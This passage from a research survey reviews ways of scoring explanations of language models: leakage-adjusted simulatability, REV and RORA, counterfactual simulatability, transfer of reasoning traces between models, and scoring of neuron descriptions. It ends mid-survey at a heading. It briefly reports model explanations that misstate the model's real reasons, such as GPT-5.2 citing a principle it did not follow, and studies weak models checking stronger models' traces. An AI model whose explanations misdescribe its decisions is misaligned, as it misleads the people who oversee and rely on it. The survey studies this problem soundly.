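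*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to explanations in ordinary language. Until then, researchers had mostly scored such explanations by how closely they resembled human ones. Suppose the right answer is A but the model chooses B. The human explanation supports A, so the model's explanation scores best if it supports A too, even though that doesn't explain why the model chose B.

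### When the explanation contains the answer

An explanation can produce a plain gain just by stating the answer. "The answer is B" lets the reader predict B every time, but it explains nothing. Explanations can also leak the answer less blatantly. One of Hase and colleagues' questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", lets a reader pick the answer without seeing the question.

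Good explanations leak too, since it is hard to justify an answer without hinting at it. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and about 97% of the time in a set where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. Throwing out every leaking explanation would therefore leave almost nothing to score. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) keeps them but limits their weight:

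1. The reader predicts the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
2. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader gets the answer from the explanation alone.
3. The gain for each item is the result with both (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the result with the input alone.
4. The score is the average gain among leaking items plus the average gain among the others, divided by two.

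Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.30, while the other 20 have an average gain of 0.05. The pooled gain is (80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.25. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.30 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.175.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the multiple-choice questions, the reader predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. But the model's explanations had mostly helped by giving the answer away, so their adjusted score was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

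The correction can still fail when many explanations leak the answer. In the worked example, suppose the reader got all 80 leaking items right when it had the explanations. Since the gain on those items was 0.30, it must have got 70% of them right without the explanations. If all 80 explanations were replaced with bare statements of the answer, the reader would still get every item right, so the gain would not change. The adjusted score would stay at 0.175, even though four fifths of the explanations would now only state the answer.

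The non-leaking group can also be too small to be informative. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group then has no items to average. If 99 explanations leak with a gain of 0.30 and the only other one has a gain of 1, the pooled gain is about 0.31 but the adjusted score is 0.65, of which the single non-leaking explanation contributes 0.5.

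Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a case in practice where the scores ranked explanations misleadingly. They had a model explain verdicts on whether a statement fitted a picture. In one condition the model received the picture, the statement and the verdict. In another it received only the verdict, so it could not say anything specific about the case. The uninformed explanations got a higher adjusted score (0.068) than the informed ones (0.047).

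The method also depends on the reader model to identify leaks correctly. When Hase and colleagues read 600 items in its place, they could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had marked as non-leaking.

### Taking the explanations away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the explanations before the test. They compare explaining a model to a university admissions committee explaining its decisions. An applicant studies past applications and their outcomes, perhaps with the committee's reasons, and then predicts the outcomes of new applications without any reasons. Reasons are useful if they teach the applicant something about how the committee decides, so a note that only repeats the outcome, such as "rejected", doesn't help.

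In the experiments, the teacher was a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each student was another model that learned to imitate it. The explanations highlighted the 10% of words that an explanation method rated as most important. One group of students learned from the reviews and the teacher's verdicts, and other groups also saw the highlights. At test time, every student saw only new reviews. The value of a set of explanations is then

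accuracy after training with explanations − accuracy after training without them

where accuracy means agreement with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong.

Pruthi and colleagues included a deliberately empty explanation that encoded the verdict. It highlighted the first tenth of the review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative, so anyone who had these highlights at test time could predict every verdict. The table shows how often one type of student agreed with the teacher after training on 2,000 reviews.

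| Highlights seen in training | Agreement with teacher (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6 |
| Attention (words the teacher weighted most heavily) | 95.2 |
| Integrated gradients (effect of each word as the input changes from blank to the full review) | 93.6 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to the teacher's verdicts on altered reviews) | 92.6 |
| The code | 88.3 |

The code made this student worse. Attention helped most, perhaps only because training pushed the student's own attention towards the highlighted words. But attention also did well with students that learned to predict the highlights instead, including a kind of model with no attention mechanism. The rankings agreed moderately well across all combinations of student and training method (average rank correlation 0.52).

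Under this design, a complete list of the teacher's weights would count as a perfect explanation, because a student could copy them and reproduce the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues block this loophole by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using students built differently from the teacher.

The design also cannot score a single explanation, only a collection large enough to learn from. The benefit of explanations depends on how many training examples the student has. In a question-answering experiment, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples but no longer helped by 16,000, because the student could then learn the teacher's habits from the examples alone.

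### What a rationale adds to the answer

Another approach keeps the explanation at test time but changes the baseline. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares a rationale, meaning a short written justification, with an empty statement that joins the question to the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the empty statement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A rationale that only repeats this statement should score about zero, while one that adds that cold slows spoilage can score higher.

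The calculation uses usable information. If b is the empty statement, r the rationale and y the answer, then

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

Chen and colleagues train one model to predict the answer from an empty statement, which combines the question and answer without explaining anything, and another to predict it from that statement plus the rationale. Their score, REV, measures how much more probable the rationale makes the answer. A negative score means that the rationale points away from the answer. On a set of commonsense questions, REV gave the empty statements low scores, while leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gave them high ones.

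Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that the baseline itself contains the answer. If the reader can already predict the answer from b, it has nothing left to learn from a good rationale. This is a serious problem for yes-or-no questions, where "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" settles whether he could. RORA therefore uses the question alone as the baseline and tries to make the reader ignore the leaked part of the rationale. It does this in three steps:

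1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because a model this simple can pick up giveaway words but can't follow an argument.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the rest of the rationale stays much the same.
3. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. The score is the improvement in the log probability of the answer over a reader that sees only the question.

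The test used yes-or-no questions with four kinds of rationale. For the Chuck Norris question, the human rationale was that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. The other three were the empty statement, "The answer is True" by itself, and the human rationale with "The answer is True" added to the end. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the measures use different scales.

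| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale + answer | Empty statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Usable information, no correction | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Adding the answer to a good rationale should hardly change its score, and the answer alone should score close to zero. Only RORA comes close to meeting both conditions. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaked the answer. REV did much better on multiple-choice questions where the options differ each time, so its failure here is partly due to the question type.

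RORA's penalty has to be tuned. If it is too weak, leaks get through, and if it is too strong, the reader stops using the rationale and every score falls towards zero. Jiang and colleagues found a fairly wide range in between that gave sensible rankings. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) had used a somewhat different set of requirements. A good measure should give its highest scores to reference rationales, react when a rationale's meaning changes, and not depend on how well the model does its task. They found that the existing measures of whether a rationale fits a model's answer each failed at least one of these requirements.

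REV and RORA address a narrower problem than simulatability. They measure how well a rationale supports an answer, whether the rationale comes from a human or a model, and they don't require the reader to predict how the explained model behaves. A model could choose an answer because it was the longest option and then write an excellent justification that would score well on both measures. Chen and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote rationales with similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA 59%. Rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones. Neither measure checks whether the rationale is true.

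### Predicting answers to new questions

An explanation of why a model answered one question should also help a reader predict how it would answer a similar one. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, a reader might expect a different diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms. *Counterfactual simulatability* tests whether predictions like this are correct on altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an explanation general if it lets the reader infer the model's answers to many other inputs, and precise if those inferences are correct. "I looked at the symptoms" is of little use because a reader can predict hardly anything from it, and a specific rule that the model does not follow is worse because it leads the reader to wrong predictions.

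This also removes the simplest form of leakage, because stating the original answer doesn't reveal the new one. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the baseline should include the original answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design. The reader sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the new question in both rounds, and the second round adds only the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar two-round test with both people and models as readers.

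Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make and explain yes-or-no judgments about cases such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's judgment on a similar case, which usually differed in one or two features. The score, a normalised gain, is the improvement in prediction accuracy from seeing the explanation, as a share of the largest improvement possible. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore scores about 33%.

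Every model's explanations helped predict its answers on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%. By subject, the gains ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes diagnoses. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Gemma 3 27B, a reader that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach 91%, compared with 35% using the explanations.

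The average also obscures explanations that misled readers. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

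Sia and colleagues derive the new question from the explanation itself. If a model says that "The dog is barking at the girl" fits a picture, and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The test gives this new statement to the model being explained, so it needs no separate reader to interpret the explanation. It works only when a program can turn the explanation's logic into a new statement, and it checks each explanation only once or twice.

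### Tests where the cause is known

Altering an input can also show what affected a model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large set of cases this way from real user conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts at one case, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

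The reader judges claims that a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The researchers know the answers because they ran the edits. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from explanations that had seemed promising enough to test.

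Karvonen and colleagues used these cases to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None helped the reader predict an edit's effect better than the conversation alone did, even though the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find quirks deliberately trained into models. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But one tool, which writes descriptions in ordinary language, explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered, and the reader had to guess the connection for the rest.

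They also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations confidently predicted the effects of specific edits and were often wrong, so they misled strong readers, but they still helped weak readers, who predicted less accurately on their own. The same explanation can therefore have a positive or negative gain, depending on what the reader could have worked out without it.

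Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created cases in which they could tell where a model's answer came from. For example, they asked a model where Newport County football club has its headquarters and gave it a passage that said Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it had used the passage, and if it answered "Newport", it had relied on what it learned in training. Other cases included two passages with different false answers, so the model's answer showed which passage it had used.

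An explanation in this study gives each word of the passage an importance score. To measure simulatability, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which source the model had used from the five highest scores. When a single passage contradicted the model's knowledge, removing words one at a time and measuring the effect typically reduced the uncertainty about the source by about 20%. Their method, MechLight, which uses the attention of one influential component of the model, reduced it by about 17%. Integrated gradients and a more standard attention method reduced it by about 9%, although both had scored well on common tests of faithfulness, which measure how much the answer changes when the highlighted words are removed or kept.

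All four methods also got worse with longer passages. When given two long passages, two of the methods tended to favour the earlier one and two the later one, regardless of which the model had used.

Attention and integrated gradients did poorly here, although they were the most helpful methods for Pruthi and colleagues' main students. The two studies used different models, tasks and versions of attention, and a method that picks out the emotional words in a film review may not be able to show whether a model relied on a passage. MechLight's result may reflect a leak, because the method chooses which component to display according to whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. The pattern of scores could therefore reveal the source even if the highlighted words were uninformative.

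### From predicting a model to describing how it decided

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe this process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these proxies differ in what they measure in each comparison and in how they combine the results, and they can rank the same explanations in different orders. Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does with related inputs, on the principle that a faithful explanation should.

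But a false explanation can still predict a model's answers perfectly. Suppose a program finds the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by calculating n(n + 1) ÷ 2, and someone explains that it adds the numbers one by one. That explanation predicts the right output for every n, so no test of the program's answers could show that it is false. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that if a scientific model with the right structure and one with the wrong structure both get perfect scores for reliability and faithfulness, no way of combining those scores can tell them apart.

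Less extreme cases are probably much more common. A lender's model might decide by postcode while its explanation cites income. Where richer and poorer people live in different places, the explanation will still predict most decisions. To expose the mismatch, a test would have to change an applicant's income and keep the postcode, or the reverse. Mayne and colleagues take their altered cases from real records to keep them realistic, but this makes such mismatches harder to detect, because real records contain fewer cases where features that usually go together are separated.

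Their own results show that an explanation can help predict a model's answers even when it is written without access to that model's reasoning. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the original benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from content that any capable model would produce in defence of that answer.

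The remaining difference was small but consistent across all five families, and Mayne and colleagues see it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues did not find this advantage when they trained two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The experiments are too different for one to refute the other, but together they suggest that any such advantage is modest.

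A true explanation can also be useless to the reader. The full list of a model's weights determines everything it does, but hardly any reader could use it to predict an answer. Even a clear and true explanation can fail if the reader lacks some other fact. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. This doesn't help the reader predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless the reader also knows the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

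A clearly wrong prediction is often more informative than a correct one. GPT-5.2's decision to swerve is good evidence that it was not following a general principle against taking action, as long as it would make the same choice if asked again. A correct prediction is compatible with many accounts of how the model decided. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat an explanation only as a claim about behaviour, such as "renaming these parameters would prevent the error", and not about the computation behind it. Such a claim may be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether a patient's age affects a diagnosis. To find out how the model used the age, someone would have to change its internal activity and see whether the diagnosis changed.

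## Passing one model's reasoning to another

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, looks like an account of how the model reached that answer. It is hard to test whether the account is faithful, but easier to test whether another model can use the trace.

In a transfer test, one model (the writer) solves a problem, and a researcher gives its reasoning trace to another model (the reader), which attempts the same problem. The researcher usually puts the trace where the reader's own reasoning would go, and the reader continues from there. Suppose the writer's trace for 17 × 24 is "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408". A reader with the whole trace can copy 408. If the researcher cuts the trace after 340, the reader has a method and a partial result but must finish the calculation. With no trace, the reader must solve the whole problem itself.

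Researchers score the answers of the model that reads a reasoning trace by accuracy or by agreement. Agreement is how often that model gives the same answer as the model that wrote the trace, or as other models that read it, whether or not the answer is right.

### Agreement and accuracy

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) passed reasoning traces among five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each asking for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. To limit leakage, another model first deleted any sentence in the trace that stated the answer.

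Sharing a trace raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%. That is higher than a single model's agreement with itself over repeated attempts, which ranged from 20% to about 50%. On a second set of tasks, where the models had to infer a rule from five examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

Accuracy on the medical questions changed much less and sometimes fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest reader, for GPT-OSS-20B, and for all five readers on average.

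| Trace given to the reader | Nemotron 1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average of five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| Reader's own | 14 | 43 | 32 |
| From Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 26 | 43 | 39 |
| From QwQ-32B | 34 | 39 | 37 |

GPT-OSS-20B did best with no trace, and the smallest model's trace cut its accuracy almost in half. Part of the rise in agreement therefore came from readers making the same mistake. They did so even when the trace did not contain the wrong answer, so they were following the faulty reasoning and not just copying its result.

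Deleting the stated answers affected some receiving models more than others. With GPT-OSS-20B's full trace, the Nemotron model scored 39%, compared with 26% when the answer was deleted and 10% with no trace, so nearly half of its gain depended on the stated answer. OpenThinker-7B scored 40% with the full trace and 44% without the answer.

Reinforcement learning can also raise agreement among the readers of a model's traces without raising their accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench and gave the same five readers traces from before and after training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreement among the readers rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%. The model's own accuracy rose from 11% to 18%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and the readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44%.

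Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood. People tended to prefer the kinds of trace that produced more agreement between models, while their preferences were less closely linked to accuracy. But this trend rests on only four kinds of trace. Two came from single models, and two came from an ensemble method in which several models propose each next sentence and another model keeps the most predictable one. Predictable sentences may simply be pleasant to read. The participants also never had to use a trace to solve a problem, since many of them lacked the medical knowledge. The study therefore measured whether people felt they understood.

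### Errors repaired and errors caused

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, tested traces from four writer models on seven reader models. They calculated the share of a reader's wrong answers that a correct trace corrected. They then prompted each writer to plant an error in its own trace, and calculated the share of the reader's right answers that the altered trace made wrong. They also measured agreement between reader and writer, and argue that agreement on wrong answers is more informative than agreement on right ones. Two models may each reach the right answer independently, but they are unlikely to reach the same wrong one by chance.

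On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, correct traces corrected 73% of the readers' errors on average, and altered traces turned 49% of their right answers wrong. The correction rate depended mainly on the reader, ranging from 49% to 99% across readers but only from 67% to 73% across writers. The damage depended more on the writer, ranging from 15% to 77% across writers. This second finding is less certain because the writer with the 15% rate, a DeepSeek-R1 model, often declined to plant an error and returned a correct trace instead. Also, a quarter of the altered traces on which three annotators agreed were incoherent, so some readers may have been confused rather than misled.

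Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Falcon3-10B agreed with the writers on 97% of all the arithmetic problems. The repair test used only problems that every writer had solved, where agreeing with the writer means being right, so Falcon3 should have repaired over 90% of its errors, but the reported figure is 49%. The two tests must have differed, perhaps in whether the trace included the final answer. Another reader, Gemma3-12B, got only 50 of 757 four-option science questions right unaided, far fewer than expected from guessing. Many of its "errors" were probably answers in the wrong format, which a trace could fix without improving the reasoning.

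### Where in the trace the help comes from

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, looked for the point at which a trace becomes useful. Three writers passed traces to four weaker readers on three kinds of problem:

- AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions that need specialist knowledge
- ZebraLogic, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own

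With complete traces, the readers almost matched the writers, falling short by an average of 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. The weakest reader had solved only 16% of the AIME problems by itself, while the writers had solved 70% to 84%. The results with complete traces may not be enough to show that this reader followed the difficult mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues then split each trace into ten parts and gave the reader the first part, then the first two, and so on. Plotting the reader's accuracy against the share of the trace it has seen gives a prefix curve. They tested the reader both when it had to answer at once and when it could continue reasoning first.

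When readers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the trace. The four readers' curves almost overlapped, as they would if all four were picking out the same number. When readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared. The same traces therefore gave readers an answer to copy in the first test and partial work to build on in the second.

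The 88.1% may overstate how much the traces helped, because it can include problems that a reader could have solved without one. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases where the reader failed with no trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. In 235 cases, the partial trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a way to break the problem into cases. In 234, it supplied intermediate results, such as a derived equation, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A model sorted the cases, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked, so the even split is a rough estimate.

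The other two benchmarks showed different patterns. On MMLU-Pro, readers that had to answer immediately got 64.4% of their first successes before the answer appeared in the trace. Their accuracies already differed before they saw any of the trace, and the better readers mostly stayed ahead until near the end. Much of this success therefore came from what the readers already knew. Some of it may have been luck, because a reader gets another chance to pick the right option each time the trace grows, and a first success counts even if the next answer is wrong.

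A ZebraLogic answer has many parts, so a trace can reveal most of it without stating the whole. When readers had to answer immediately, 40.1% of their first successes came before the complete answer appeared, but the trace had given an average of 82.8% of the parts by the time they succeeded. That average was only 37.7% when readers could continue reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among readers could show that a partial trace was sufficient, which would let the writer stop early. On AIME, with four readers answering at once, stopping at the first agreement left accuracy 11.9 points below the writer's. A third of those agreements came before the answer had appeared. Waiting until the readers gave the same answer at two successive points removed the loss but used 82% of the trace. By then the readers were usually agreeing on a number the writer had already stated.

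### Problems beyond the reader

Partial traces were much less useful in an earlier study of harder problems. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave each of ten models mathematics problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts, along with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace to continue from. On the problems that were this hard for all ten models, none had a success rate above 9.2%.

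Readers averaged 26.7% on their own lists of hard problems, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the answer. Even when a trace contained the correct answer, readers sometimes rejected it and gave a wrong one. Receiving traces from the model that had trained them did not help.

The two studies are probably compatible. Li and Goyal removed nearly every problem that a reader could solve alone, while the readers in Cheng and colleagues' study could solve many of the problems on a good attempt. Cheng and colleagues also counted a success at any point along the trace, which gave readers several chances at each problem. Partial work seems to help most when the reader could almost have solved the problem without it.

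Using another model's reasoning is also a separate skill from solving problems. Li and Goyal interrupted a reader's own reasoning with part of a trace for a different problem and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. They used problems that all the tested models had solved on every attempt. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of 15 models at mathematics when working alone, recovered 33% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, far weaker alone, recovered 98%. A low transfer score can therefore result from a reader that handles unfamiliar text badly.

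### Scoring the whole prefix curve

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, turned the prefix curve into two scores for comparing writers. The first, first-order transfer utility (FOTU), is the readers' average accuracy over the whole curve:

FOTU = (1 ÷ |X|) × Σ μ(x)

Here X is the set of points taken at every 2% of the trace's length, |X| is the number of points, and μ(x) is the readers' average accuracy at point x. The example below uses only five points.

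| Writer | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | FOTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |

A test with complete traces would give both writers 0.9. FOTU favours writer A because its earlier steps are useful too.

Second-order transfer utility (SOTU) measures how evenly the readers' first successes are spread along the trace. If h(x) is the share of first successes that come at point x, then for each reader

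SOTU = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log |X|

and the final score is the average over readers. With five points, the score is 1 if a fifth of the first successes come at each point, and 0 if they all come at the same one. If half come at the first point and half at the last, it is log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 0.43. The purpose is to penalise writers that state the answer immediately or hold back everything important until the end.

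The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests (LSAT). It deliberately used weak models as its two main readers, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. They could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the partial trace. FOTU does not subtract the reader's score without a trace, so it doesn't measure how much the trace improves that score. But Roytburg and colleagues compared the writers on problems that all 12 had solved, so the missing baseline should affect every writer equally.

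More accurate writers tended to have slightly lower FOTU scores, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came 11th on FOTU, while OpenReasoning-32B came second on FOTU with an accuracy of 58%. Kimi-K2 was one exception, ranking third in accuracy and first on FOTU. The reported margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, reflects variation among traces but not the choice of models, so a different dozen models could give a noticeably different correlation.

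The choice of reader made little difference to the ranking of writers. The two main readers' FOTU rankings correlated at 0.90 on average. A 7-billion-parameter reader's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. Rankings from stronger readers, including one with 70 billion parameters, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. However, there was some sign that writers ranked higher when the reader came from the same model family. With a Qwen reader, writers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT.

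### Controls for length and leaked answers

Longer traces had higher FOTU scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Length did not explain the negative correlation between FOTU scores and accuracy, which was still −0.37 after adjusting for length. But length may explain much of the FOTU ranking. Scores before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.73 across all three problem sets together, but only 0.41 within MATH and 0.44 within GPQA, neither of which was statistically significant with 12 writers.

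SOTU correlates even more strongly with length, at −0.91. This is probably because readers make a new attempt every three sentences, so a long trace gives them many early chances to succeed by luck.

To check for leakage, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated FOTU using only the partial traces in which their detector had not found the answer. The new rankings correlated with the old at 0.84 on average, so most writers kept roughly the same position. However, Kimi-K2 dropped from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, which means much of its lead came from answers that a reader could copy. Even the corrected scores may include some copying, because the MATH detector missed about a quarter of the stated answers in a check against human labels.

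Copying is not the whole explanation, though. Traces that ended in a wrong answer did mislead readers, lowering their accuracy by an average of 33 points. But writers with high FOTU scores on correct traces also tended to have high scores on wrong ones (correlations of 0.64 to 0.81). If their readers had mostly copied final answers, they should have done especially badly with wrong traces.

### Whether weak models can check the traces

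Weak models may have to check the work of stronger ones, which is a practical reason to want traces that weak models can use. Roytburg and colleagues gave Phi-3-Mini complete traces and asked it whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained errors that another model had planted, and others contained natural errors from problems that most of the models that wrote traces had failed.

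The table shows the correlations between a writer's FOTU score and Phi-3-Mini's F-score at this task. The adjusted columns account for trace length.

| Problems | Planted errors | Planted, adjusted | Natural errors | Natural, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

The evidence is strong for mathematics, partial for the logic puzzles and absent for science. Among the adjusted figures, only the 0.75 is statistically significant. The difference between subjects makes sense because a weak model can check a line of algebra from the trace alone, but it needs to know chemistry to check a claim about chemistry. On GPQA, Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance at telling right traces from wrong ones.

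The choice of checker also mattered more here than in the transfer test. For OLMo-3-7B on MATH, the unadjusted correlation was 0.84 with planted errors but 0.14 with natural ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation with planted errors was −0.61, but that model did worse than chance at the task, so its result is weak evidence about the traces.

Which model wrote the trace could still make a large difference. On natural MATH errors, Phi-3-Mini's F-score was 0.85 with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.47 with traces from GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-OSS-120B was the more accurate of the two. Training a model only for correct answers does nothing to prevent this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also rewards the model when another model can finish the problem correctly from its trace, cut off at a random point.

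### What a successful transfer can mean

A reader that succeeds with a trace may have copied the answer, built on the writer's partial work, or solved the problem by its own ability. Testing the reader under several conditions helps separate these explanations. Suppose a reader solves 20 of 100 problems alone, 60 when the trace stops just before the answer, and 90 with the whole trace. Its own ability accounts for about 20 successes, the partial work for another 40, and the end of the trace for the last 30. The reader needs the same opportunity to reason in each condition, or gains from extra reasoning will look like a benefit of the trace.

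The subtraction is only approximate, because a trace can also make the reader miss questions it would otherwise have got right, as the smallest model's traces did for GPT-OSS-20B. The last 30 are also ambiguous, because the reader may have copied the final number or may have needed the last step of the argument. One could test this by changing the stated answer to a wrong one and leaving the reasoning intact. A reader that copies would then give the wrong answer, while one that follows the reasoning could still give the right one.

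## Scoring descriptions of a model's internal state by reconstruction

A reasoning trace contains only what a model writes down. Much of the model's processing happens in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. An activation can contain information about the topic, the user or the words the model is about to write, but people can't read this from the numbers. Researchers have therefore used language models to describe activations in ordinary language, and they score each description by how well another model can reconstruct the activation from it.

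### Predicting the activity of one neuron

An early test on a large scale described neurons one at a time. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activity on a given token is one number. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the three steps:

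1. GPT-4 read five excerpts on which the neuron had been especially active, each 64 tokens long, and wrote a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Only about 1,000 neurons (0.33%) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring description only captures a correlation. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases.

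High-scoring descriptions were often wrong even about when the neuron was active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the 0.6% of descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highest. When a description implied that its neuron should be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

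*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers usually run the prediction step only on text that activates the unit, so they don't learn whether the description also fits text that doesn't activate it. The method is still in use, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

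### How a natural language autoencoder works

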